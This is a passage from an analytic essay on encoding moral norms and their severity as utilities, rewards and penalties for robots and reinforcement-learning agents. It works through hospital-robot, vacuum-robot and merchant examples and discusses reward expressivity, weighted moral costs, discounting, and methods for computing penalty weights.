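| Stop safely | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve into the cabinet and destroy the laptop | −1 | −8 |
| Stop in the doorway and delay the nurse | −10 | −5 |
| Knock the visitor down | −50 | −2 |

Both functions rank the safe stop highest, so both classify it as right and the other three actions as wrong. But they rank those three in opposite orders. Once the brakes fail and the safe stop is no longer available, a robot using one function destroys the laptop, while a robot using the other knocks the visitor down. A designer who tested the robot only while its brakes worked would have no warning of this.

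Brown shows that more verdicts would, in a sense, settle the order. If a theory gives a verdict on every possible list of options, including lists of just two, at most one ranking fits those verdicts. We could ask which act is right when the robot can only hit the cabinet or the visitor, then do the same for the other pairs.

But many theories do not answer such questions. An absolutist holds that both options are wrong. Schroeder discusses a theory of Robert Nozick's that values happiness but places strict constraints on how we may treat people. The constraints divide actions into permitted and forbidden but do not distinguish among the forbidden ones. Anyone who turns this theory into a single ranking has to invent an order for the wrongs. Schroeder notes that in a system by the logician Paul McNamara, such a theory would rank all permitted actions above all forbidden ones and rank each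 group by happiness. This has the same structure as the fallback that Scheutz criticised, in which the robot uses its ordinary utility to choose among forbidden actions.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the recipe, if the original theory holds that one act is morally better than another by some degree, the ranking should reflect that degree. A utility function can therefore represent severity, but only if the moral theory specifies it. Even a complete order of the wrongs wouldn't determine how much worse one wrong is than another. That difference matters under risk, which Brown sets aside for simplicity.

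### What rewards for single steps can express

In a Markov decision process, the designer assigns a reward to each step instead of a number to a whole course of action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such rewards can express three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it identifies cases that no reward depending only on the current step can express.

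One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no such reward makes all four better than every policy that mixes directions. In another example, which has two states and two actions, the robot should take each action in exactly one state.

We can see why this fails by turning it into a question of fairness. A hospital robot has time to take one patient into the garden in the morning and one in the afternoon. Anna and Ben both want to go, and each should get one turn. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for taking Anna or Ben in the morning, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards in the afternoon:

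- Anna, then Ben: a₁ + b₂
- Ben, then Anna: b₁ + a₂
- Anna twice: a₁ + a₂
- Ben twice: b₁ + b₂

The totals for the two fair plans add up to a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂, and so do the totals for the two unfair plans. The fair plans therefore cannot both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Discounting the afternoon's rewards doesn't change this.

Such cases also arise among randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting they tested, and in nearly every setting some sets could not be expressed by any reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A designer would have to use the algorithm with care, because a task that has a suitable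 reward in each of two hospitals may have no single reward that works in both.

The problem largely disappears if we only want one particular policy to be ranked best. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some step-by-step reward. But they add that finding the optimal policy is often impossible in complex environments, so the order of the other policies matters too. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about a grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the designer specifies only the best route to the goal, nothing distinguishes a robot that stays at the start from one that walks into the fire, which is the problem of severity applied to policies.

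The usual fix is to add history to the state. If the robot's afternoon state records who went out in the morning, the designer can reward taking the other patient, and both fair plans then score higher than both unfair ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) extends this to any preferences between histories, and between gambles over them, that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Such preferences have a utility function, so the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far.

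This may require the robot to remember everything. With two possible actions at each step, there are over a million sequences of 20 actions. Often the robot can remember much less, and in the garden case it needs only a single fact. Reward machines track the few past events that matter and set the reward accordingly. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reward machines can express an ordering with the same structure as the garden case. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises a more permissive design, in which rewards can depend on the entire trajectory, as needlessly complicated.

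Bowling and colleagues also identify exactly when a robot can do without history. Its preferences must meet one further condition. If the same step precedes two possible continuations, it may reduce how much better one is than the other, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may not reverse their order. The garden case violates this condition because the better choice for the afternoon depends on what happened in the morning. Many moral norms violate it too. Leaving a patient's room may be fine unless the robot promised to stay, and opening a drawer may be wrong unless its owner gave permission. A robot whose state omits promises and permissions cannot receive the right rewards for these actions.

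Some rankings cannot be written as a utility function even when utility can depend on the robot's history. Suppose a hospital wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of hurting someone stays at or below 10%. A slow plan makes 6 deliveries with a 5% chance of injury, and a fast plan makes 10 with a 15% chance, so the hospital prefers the slow plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the chosen plan or stays parked. The chance of injury falls to 2.5% for the slow plan and 7.5% for the fast one. Both are now within the limit, so the hospital prefers the fast plan, which makes 5 deliveries on average instead of 3. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce this reversal, because the chance of staying parked adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can violate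 von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Whether that counts against the limits or against the conditions is open to dispute.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about robots with several rewards, such as one for deliveries and one for obeying norms. If any single step-by-step reward can reproduce the desired ordering of policies, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Apart from special cases, a single reward therefore cannot represent maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another, or ranking policies by their lowest score on any of the rewards. They also show that a step-by-step reward typically cannot express requirements about what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

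Using several numbers removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards with more than one component can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which one number per step is not enough and the reward needs two components in strict order of priority. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an overview of this research, suggests treating rewards as a notation whose meaning lies in the preferences they express. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and the −50 for knocking the visitor down has meaning only through the choices it leads to.

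### Does it matter if the restatement explains nothing?

Critics have long called consequentializing a gimmick because, they say, it lists whatever a theory condemns as a bad feature of the outcome without explaining why the act is wrong. W. D. Ross argued that we should think broken promises bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. In the restated theory, breaking a promise is wrong because broken promises are bad. Christopher Howard (not the Howard of the proof above) gives a similar objection using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that killing the sixth would be wrong because of that person's value, whereas under an agent-relative ranking it would be wrong because of your preference for keeping your own hands clean.

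The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that both explanations can be true. The victim's value may give you a reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill, and that preference may make killing wrong. Defenders also argue independently for agent-relative rankings, on the grounds that people bear a special responsibility for what they do themselves. These replies seem to answer the charge of arbitrariness, but someone who thinks that wrongness comes first has little reason to be persuaded.

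Other philosophers represent moral theories numerically without claiming that the numbers explain why an action is right. Seth Lazar restates his non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who model duties and virtues in a similar way, admit that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications behind those duties and virtues. Similarly, if a designer only needs a robot to choose well, and its numbers lead to the right choices, it makes no difference to the patient whether the numbers also explain those choices.

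The reasons matter again in situations nobody checked. Suppose Abe's patient decides she would rather sleep and tells Abe to leave. A function that subtracts 3 whenever Abe fails to do what it promised will keep it at her bedside. A designer who had asked why promises bind would have seen that the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it, and would have included that exception in the definition of a broken promise.

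The format can also influence which moral considerations are included. In Schroeder's example from health economics, analysts commonly add up health benefits without regard to who receives them. They could include a concern for fair distribution, and many agree that it matters, but they rarely do. A robot's designer who starts from a total of costs may likewise leave out fairness between Anna and Ben.

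Schroeder also worries that a single ranking can obscure differences between kinds of wrongs. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, for example, acts wrongly even though the results are better than those of a permitted alternative. A single ranking has to place this act below every permitted one, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity, although the two wrongs are very different and may call for different responses. A robot could preserve the distinction by storing the good an act does separately from the constraint it breaks, but it would then need a way to combine the two when choosing an action.

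## What happens when moral costs are added to ordinary costs?

The simplest way to combine an act's benefits with its wrongness is subtraction. The designer multiplies the severity of a wrong by a weight and subtracts the result, the action's moral cost, from its ordinary utility:

utility = ordinary utility − weight × severity

Researchers still propose objectives of this form. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) defines an agent's objective as its task reward minus a multiple of its deviation from norms, summed over future steps, with later steps discounted. The paper calls the multiplier the "conscience strength".

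### How the weight changes the robot's choice

For the hospital robot with failing brakes, the formula gives:

- Destroy the laptop: −8 − 1 × weight
- Delay the nurse: −5 − 10 × weight
- Knock the visitor down: −2 − 50 × weight

With a weight of zero, the robot knocks the visitor down, as before. As the weight w rises, that option loses value fastest. It has the same value as delaying the nurse when −2 − 50w = −5 − 10w, which gives w = 0.075. Delaying the nurse has the same value as destroying the laptop when −5 − 10w = −8 − w, which gives w = 1/3. The robot therefore knocks the visitor down when w is below 0.075, delays the nurse when w is between 0.075 and 1/3, and destroys the laptop when w is above 1/3. The table shows one weight from each range.

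| Weight | Laptop | Nurse | Visitor | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −8.05 | −5.5 | −4.5 | Knocks the visitor down |
| 0.2 | −8.2 | −7 | −12 | Delays the nurse |
| 1 | −9 | −15 | −52 | Destroys the laptop |

All three robots have the same, correct severity scores, but two of them still choose badly. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) warn in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* that small changes to an objective function can cause large changes in behaviour. Here, raising the weight from 0.07 to 0.08 makes the robot delay the nurse instead of hitting the visitor.

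The weight is an exchange rate between severity and the robot's own costs, so it depends on the units of both. Suppose an engineer switches the ordinary costs from minutes to seconds but leaves the weight at 1. The ordinary costs are multiplied by 60, the three utilities become −481, −310 and −170, and the robot again chooses to knock the visitor down.

Adding the two costs also makes the distances between severity scores matter, even though each outcome is certain. If the delay had a severity of 30 instead of 10, the outcomes would still rank in the same order of severity, but no weight would make the robot stop in the doorway, even if the hospital considered the delay a reasonable compromise. The robot would switch from the visitor straight to the cabinet at a weight of about 0.12. The doorway's ordinary utility is halfway between the other two, so the robot chooses it at some weight only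 if its severity is below 25.5, the halfway point between 1 and 50.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes the same limit for learned policies and tests another effect of adding costs. The agents played Craftax, a survival game, under a rule against killing harmless creatures such as cows. Each kill carried a fixed penalty, so three kills in one game received the same total penalty as one kill in each of three games. An agent trained with a low weight on this penalty killed more than once in 13.8% of games. Another agent's score for a game counted for almost nothing once it had killed twice, and that agent killed more than once in only 0.4% of games.

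The weighted agent scored slightly higher and killed at nearly twice the rate overall, so more lenient training explains part of this gap. A fairer comparison is with an agent whose weight the program adjusted during training to meet a target average number of kills. That agent earned almost the same score as the strict agent and killed more than once in 1.3% of games. In a second task, which limited how much wood an agent could cut, the corresponding figures were 55% and 10%, although one training run in that task collapsed.

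How wrongs are spread matters for some kinds of wrong but not for others. The deaths of three cows are equally bad whether they happen in one game or across three. But delaying one patient three times may be worse than delaying three patients once each, and a fixed cost per delay cannot represent that difference.

### The price of carrying a wounded person

Scheutz objects to adding the two kinds of cost because a change in the ordinary costs alone can reverse a grave moral decision. In his example, a robot finds a severely wounded person and can carry the person to hospital or call for help and wait. He gives no numbers, but waiting might have a moral cost of 20, because the person may die, and an energy cost of 1. Carrying might have a moral cost of 2, because it hurts the person, and an energy cost of 10. The totals would be 21 for waiting and 12 for carrying, so the robot would carry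 the person. If the hospital stood on a steep hill and carrying took 30 units of energy, the moral costs would stay the same, but the total for carrying would rise to 32 and the robot would wait.

The hospital robot has the same weakness even at a weight of 1. Suppose something blocks the doorway and hitting the cabinet would wreck the robot, raising the ordinary cost from 8 to 60. Hitting the cabinet then has a utility of −61 and knocking down the visitor has a utility of −52, so the robot knocks down the visitor.

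Scheutz finds it intuitive that no energy cost should keep the robot from helping the wounded person directly. Energy would therefore have to count for less when a life is at stake. The designer added moral costs to make the calculation reflect what is at stake, but would now have to adjust the ordinary costs to the moral situation as well. Scheutz leaves open how to combine the two kinds of cost and suggests that the method might have to vary with a situation's "moral charge".

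One reply is that the weight on the moral costs was too low. If that weight is w, carrying the person has a total cost of 2w plus the energy used, and waiting has a total cost of 20w + 1. The robot therefore carries the person as long as the energy used is below 18w + 1. That limit is 19 for a weight of 1 and 181 for a weight of 10. If the battery holds 500 units, a weight of 28 raises the limit to 505, which is more than the robot can use. A large enough weight therefore solves the problem for a machine with known limits on its ordinary costs.

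However, the same weight applies to every other wrong. Suppose driving noisily past a sleeping patient has a severity of 0.5. At a weight of 28, the robot would spend up to 14 units of energy on a detour to avoid the noise, more than it needs to carry a wounded person over level ground. The designer could lower the score for noise to prevent this, but the scores would then depend on the size of the battery as well as on how serious the wrongs are.

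Another reply is to give moral costs strict priority, so that the robot compares them first and uses energy only to break ties. It then carries the person up any hill. But it would also empty its battery to avoid the slightest noise, and might be unable to fetch medicine afterwards. A defender can answer that failing to fetch medicine is a moral cost too and belongs in the comparison. I think this answer is right, but it requires the designer to trace what each unit of energy could have done for somebody. (Strict priority also faces difficulties when outcomes are uncertain.)

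One recent system changes how it combines penalties with ordinary costs depending on the situation. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025), a simulated car incurs 1 to 3 penalty points for each traffic rule it breaks. It normally minimizes penalties first and travel time second, but in an emergency it reverses that order. On one journey, the normal plan takes 67 units of time and incurs no penalty, while the emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points.

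Without a further rule, the emergency car would drive through a crossing full of pedestrians, because stopping for them takes time. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a penalty of 50 points for breaking the rules that protect pedestrians and children near school buses. But when time has strict priority, even 50 points cannot outweigh one unit of time. A separate constraint provides the protection by excluding every plan with a penalty of that size. The number 50 only marks the rules to which the constraint applies.

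This system fits Scheutz's suggestion, since a person tells the car whether there is an emergency and its priorities change accordingly. But time matters more in an emergency because somebody may die while waiting. If the moral cost of each plan included that danger, the car might not need two modes. A single fixed rule could also let a robot weigh energy against minor wrongs but not against any wrong above a certain severity. A robot with this rule would carry the wounded person and accept a little noise. The example of the wounded person is a good objection to a sum with one fixed weight, but it doesn't show that the rule must change between situations.

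### Suspending a norm at a cost

Scheutz later helped to develop a planner that treats norms and other goals differently. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at all future steps"), F ("at some future step") and U ("until") to ordinary propositional logic. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

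| Norm | Formula, slightly simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬talking) | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

The planner turns each formula into an automaton, which changes state as events occur to track the status of that norm. The planner then combines the automata with a Markov decision process, so that the robot's state includes the status of every norm as well as the condition of the rooms.

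An existing method searches such a model for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying all the formulas. If the norms conflict and the robot cannot satisfy all of them, every policy has a probability of zero, so the method ranks a policy that leaves a room dirty the same as one that injures somebody. Scheutz's simpler robot had the same problem when it had no permissible actions.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms. At each step, along with its physical action, the robot chooses for every norm whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended norm stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The violation cost of a whole course of action is:

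violation cost = sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1, which Kasenberg and Scheutz set to 0.99.

The planner looks for parts of the combined model where the robot can stay forever while satisfying its norms, except at steps where it suspends them. It calculates the lowest expected violation cost within those parts, then finds how to reach them from every other state at the lowest expected cost. This gives a list of the best actions in each state, and a second algorithm can then pursue goals or rewards using only those actions. As it acts, the robot also reconsiders at each step which norms it should count as having suspended in the past, so that it can respond sensibly to bad luck.

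Norms therefore have strict priority over other goals, but are traded off against each other in a weighted sum. If the designer treats energy as one of the other goals, the robot will carry the wounded person however steep the hill is. But two of the vacuum robot's norms protect ordinary interests, its cleaning work and its own condition, and these are weighed against human safety. With a weight of 200 for damage to itself and 40,000 for injury to a person, the robot should accept guaranteed damage to prevent a single risk of injury greater than 1 in 200, but not a smaller one.

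### Puddles and broken glass

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner in a simulation with two rooms. A person moves between the rooms with a probability of 0.125 at each step and, in most of the tests, also makes messes. The robot has a limited battery and can withstand only a limited amount of damage.

In the simplest test, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It cannot keep both rooms clean all the time, because new messes appear and its battery runs down. It vacuums as long as it can and then suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would permanently stop it from cleaning.

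The next test adds the norm against damage, along with a puddle that would harm the robot but evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and vacuuming the puddle costs 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans it while waiting.

In the next case, broken glass replaces the puddle. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but leaving it there injures the person if they enter the room, and the robot cannot warn them. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, where the 1 is for neglecting the cleaning and the rest is for the risk that the person walks in. Vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums the glass despite the damage.

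In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. Reaching the person takes one step, and there is an 80% chance the call will still be on, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass where it is, which means suspending the cleaning norm forever at a cost of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor.

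The robot behaves sensibly in all four tests by comparing how much is at stake, which a list of forbidden actions could not do. But the tests provide little evidence about whether the weights are right. In the broken-glass case, for example, any injury weight above 1,592 would make one step of delay outweigh the damage.

### Who sets the weights?

Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand, and their planner needs them in advance. Tummala and Inclezan likewise leave experts in ethics and in the domain to set the penalties. Other researchers compute weights by algorithm or learn them from human behaviour, but the planner still uses whatever weights it is given.

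Svegliato and colleagues argue that this planner cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, because real-valued weights define both the task and the ethical requirements. The criticism is fair where designers write the task as a norm, as with cleaning, but it doesn't apply to goals that the planner leaves to the second algorithm.

Svegliato and colleagues propose limiting moral penalties instead of trading them off against ordinary costs. The robot does its task as well as it can, provided that its total expected penalty stays within a tolerance. If we use the hospital robot's severity scores as penalties, a tolerance of 5 allows the robot only to destroy the laptop. A tolerance of 20 also allows it to delay the nurse, which it does because that option has the higher ordinary utility. A tolerance of 0.5 rules out all three actions and leaves the robot without a policy. Svegliato and colleagues advise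 developers to reconsider the system in such cases, but that doesn't help when the robot is already moving towards a visitor.

They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a simulated car obey moral requirements, once by editing its reward function and once by setting penalties and a tolerance. The requirements allowed the car to drive a little too fast at most once per trip on average, and never at high speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. With the tolerance, every expert produced the best policy that met the requirements. With the edited rewards, most produced policies that either broke the requirements or made the car drive more slowly than necessary. The experts took an average of 24 minutes with the tolerance and 45 with the rewards.

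This is direct evidence that people find it hard to express a moral requirement as a penalty. But the study was small, and "at most once on average" is already a tolerance. Experts asked to have the car trade off a patient's pain against breaking a rule might have found penalties easier to set.

### Long wrongs and distant wrongs

The vacuum robot incurs a penalty for every step during which it suspends a norm. This works for a dirty floor, which is arguably twice as bad if it stays dirty for twice as long. It works less well for other wrongs, because the number of steps can depend on how the designer divides up the task. Tummala and Inclezan's car also incurs a penalty at each step, which takes it from one location on its map to the next. If the designer marks an extra location halfway along a road, the penalty for speeding down that road doubles.

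Costs that grow with time also allow trivial wrongs to outweigh grave ones. Without discounting, a floor that stayed dirty for more than 40,000 steps (about 11 hours at one second per step) would cost more than an injury. A discount factor of 0.99 prevents this, because even a floor that stays dirty forever then costs only 100 in total.

The same discounting reduces the weight of future injuries. A wrong 69 steps ahead counts half as much as the same wrong now, and an injury 528 steps ahead counts less than immediate damage to the robot. Alcaraz points out that it is sometimes better to commit a violation immediately because a worse one will otherwise become unavoidable. The vacuum robot can plan for this, but it gives less weight to preventing the worse violation the further away that violation is.

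Suppose that, in the broken glass example, the robot cannot warn anyone and the person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of stepping on the glass at each time step. Leaving the glass costs 1 + 40,000 / 50,000 = 1.8 per time step, and the discounted total over an unlimited future is 1.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 180. This is less than 200, so the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever, although somebody will almost certainly step on it eventually.

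The discount factor can also determine what the robot does in conflicts where nobody gets hurt. In the phone-call test, raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.995 with the same weights would double the cost of leaving the glass from 100 to 200. With the interruption, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Few people would think of setting the discount factor as a moral judgement.

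Kasenberg and Scheutz call it "debatable" whether future violations should count for less, but they discount them because the robot will have to suspend its cleaning norm repeatedly. Without discounting, every policy would have an infinite cost and the planner could not compare them. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" that may suit financial markets but leads robots dangerously far from the true cost. It proves that, for suitable costs and discount factors, the policy with the lowest discounted cost can have an infinite true cost even when a policy with a finite one exists. This happens in the glass example, where the robot avoids a single cost of 200 but incurs a cost of 1.8 at every step forever.

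The alternatives to discounting also have drawbacks. The planner could count costs for only a fixed number of steps, but it would then ignore everything that happens later. It could also minimize the average cost per step, which *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* mentions as another way to keep costs finite. But as Kasenberg and Scheutz observe, temporary violations then don't matter at all. One injury adds 40,000 to the total, which averages to zero over an unlimited number of steps. Averaging therefore seems worse than discounting for representing severity.

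According to a later paper, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), no general and robust method translates temporal-logic requirements into discounted rewards without changing which policy is best, but a translation into average rewards does exist. The paper's learning algorithm covers requirements that can still be met after any bad start. This includes "clean every room again and again" but excludes "never injure anyone", because a single injury violates that requirement permanently. These methods also aim to satisfy a requirement and don't by themselves determine which one to give up when two conflict.

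### Too many norms to plan with

The planner's computing time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. For each physical action, the robot can keep or suspend each norm separately, which gives 16 combinations for the vacuum robot's four norms and more than a million for 20. The number of states also grows, because each norm adds an automaton. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that the method becomes unworkable even for moderately sized sets of norms.

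The robot can do most of this work before it starts to act, but only if it already knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that robots rarely know this in practice. A hospital robot whose brakes fail unexpectedly would have to plan again with new probabilities while still moving.

One proposal is to use heuristics to select the norms likely to be relevant, so that the robot plans with only a few at a time. Planning with four norms would take much less computation than planning with 20. But violating a norm that was left out adds no cost to the plan, however high the norm's weight. If the norm against injury were left out because nobody was in the room with the broken glass, the robot would leave the glass on the floor.

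## How large must a penalty be, and does its size measure severity?

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the vacuum robot's weights by hand. A designer can instead decide which behaviour the robot should learn and compute the smallest penalty that makes this behaviour score best. This gives an exact penalty, but its size depends on how much the robot would gain from the transgression, which may have little to do with how serious the transgression is.

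### The smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, start with separate rewards for an agent's own task and for ethical behaviour. The ethical reward is negative when the agent violates a norm and positive when it does something praiseworthy. The agent then learns from a single number:

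reward = task reward + weight × ethical reward

An ethical policy maximizes both parts of the ethical reward. The designer wants the agent to learn whichever ethical policy is best for the task, so the weight must be high enough that every other policy scores lower.

The algorithm first computes the policies that score highest for at least one positive weight. These policies belong to the convex hull, and the algorithm can ignore all others. It then picks out the ethical policy among them and finds the weight above which that policy scores higher than the rest.

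Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this on a small game in which an agent finds garbage blocking its way. The agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step before that. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and 10 for putting it in a bin. Each of three policies scores highest for some weight. The table gives their discounted totals from the start of the game.

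| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Scores highest when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Get rid of it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The bin is worth 2.4 instead of 10 because the agent takes several steps to reach it and later rewards count for less. At a weight of 0.7, taking the garbage to the bin scores 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as getting rid of it harmlessly. At a weight of 0.71, an agent that learned by trial and error took the garbage to the bin.

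At that weight, the penalty for hitting the other agent is 7.1 points, although just over 2.4 would have been enough to prevent it. The penalty is higher because the same weight also has to make the trip to the bin worthwhile. If the bin were closer, a lower weight would be enough, and the penalty for hitting the other agent would be smaller.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight on the ethical reward always exists in a finite problem, provided that an ethical policy exists. Any unethical policy gets less ethical reward than an ethical policy, so a high enough weight gives it a lower total score. The designer only has to find the unethical policy that needs the highest weight.

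The same reasoning gives the weight of one third above which the hospital robot with failing brakes destroys the laptop. For each worse option, we divide what the robot would save by choosing it instead of the cabinet by the severity it would add:

- Delay the nurse: (8 − 5) / (10 − 1) = 1/3
- Knock the visitor down: (8 − 2) / (50 − 1) = 0.12

The weight must exceed the larger of these numbers.

### The same wrong at a higher price

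Suppose the cabinet is made of steel, so that swerving into it costs the robot 80 instead of 8. The three severity scores stay the same, but the calculation changes:

- Delay the nurse: (80 − 5) / (10 − 1) = 8.3
- Knock the visitor down: (80 − 2) / (50 − 1) = 1.6

The robot now needs a weight above 8.3 to swerve. The penalty for knocking the visitor down, which is the weight times 50, rises from about 17 to about 417, even though knocking a visitor down is no worse than before. Similarly, a city may need higher parking fines in the centre than in a suburb because drivers gain more from parking illegally in the centre, even if both offences are equally serious.

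A single weight preserves the proportions between the severity scores. Whatever the weight's size, the penalty for knocking the visitor down is 50 times the penalty for destroying the laptop. The designer can therefore represent severity in the ethical reward and use the weight only to make the robot act on it.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) present a later version of the method in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that rates actions from −1 for the most blameworthy to 1 for the most praiseworthy. But when they turn this definition into rewards, they keep only the positive ratings and subtract 1 for every violated norm, so the ratings of how blameworthy an action is have no effect on the reward.

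This does no harm if the robot can avoid every violation, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume, because it will then learn to commit none. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell in setting true moral dilemmas aside. Russell argues that there are good arguments for every solution to such a dilemma, so a machine that decides wrongly causes no more harm than a human would. The hospital robot's situation is different, because there is no good argument for knocking the visitor down. With the same penalty of 1 for each option, the robot would knock the visitor down at any weight, just as it did when it counted violations.

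The 2022 version also changes the units of the ethical reward in the garbage game, from 10 and −10 to 1 and −1, and the smallest sufficient weight rises from 0.7 to 7.

### From an order of norms to a set of penalties

Some designers may know which values matter most but not by how much. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) start from a ranked list of values and compute a weight for each using linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a sum under linear constraints. Here the constraints require the policy that respects the ranking to score higher than every other policy.

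The ranking has to come from outside the method. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that this approach assumes a complete ranking of values in which "achievement", the value for the agent's own task, never comes first. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car learns different behaviour when the ranking of its values changes.

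In the 2023 version of the car example, safety ranks above comfort and comfort above achievement. The ethical reward is −10 both for running into a pedestrian and for driving over a bump. The program gives achievement a weight of 1, comfort 0.75 and safety 0.55, so the weighted penalty is 7.5 for the bump and 5.5 for the pedestrian. The paper is inconsistent about which reward belongs to safety and which to comfort, so these two penalties may be swapped. Even then, the penalty for running into a pedestrian would be only about 1.4 times the penalty for driving over a bump. The weights only need to make the car avoid both, which it learns to do.

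In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted this approach to norms that can conflict. Their restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic formulas that describe how each norm can be violated. The agent receives a penalty whenever one of these formulas becomes true.

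The designer supplies only a strict order of norms. The desired policy has the lowest discounted number of violations of the top norm. If several policies tie, the desired one is whichever of them has the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on down the list. Linear programming then finds the penalties with the smallest total that make this policy score highest. Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy optimal under these penalties respects the order.

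One test of the method uses a simulated merchant that collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Its more important norm is to reach the market before sunset after leaving home, and its less important norm is to stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With only the less important norm, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. With both, it crosses the first dangerous area and reaches the market on time, but avoids a second one that leads to more resources.

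The program set a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline is the more important norm.

### Why the more important norm got the smaller penalty

Neufeld and colleagues do not explain this result, but their constraints may explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that staying at home earns the merchant nothing, a trip through one dangerous area earns 45, and a longer trip through two earns 100. The order of norms requires the shorter trip.

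The longer trip earns 55 more and enters one more dangerous area, so the penalty for danger must exceed 55. With a penalty of 55, the shorter trip is worth 45 − 55 = −10. The penalty for missing the deadline then only has to exceed 10 to make staying at home worse than the shorter trip. The norm against danger is less important but needs the larger penalty, because the merchant would profit from breaking it a second time. The more important norm requires going to the market, which already earns the merchant money, so a smaller penalty is enough.

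The way the method counts repeated violations may also have contributed. After a violation of either norm, the automaton that tracks it returns to its initial state, so the next violation brings a new penalty. Each dangerous square on the merchant's route therefore counts separately. As the deadline's formula is written, the merchant also violates that norm at every step it spends at home after dark. Four such violations bring penalties of 62 before discounting, which is more than the penalty for entering a dangerous area once. The 15.5 is the penalty for a single violation, so it may understate the total penalty for staying at home all evening. The published results don't show how much of the difference comes from profit and how much from repeated violations.

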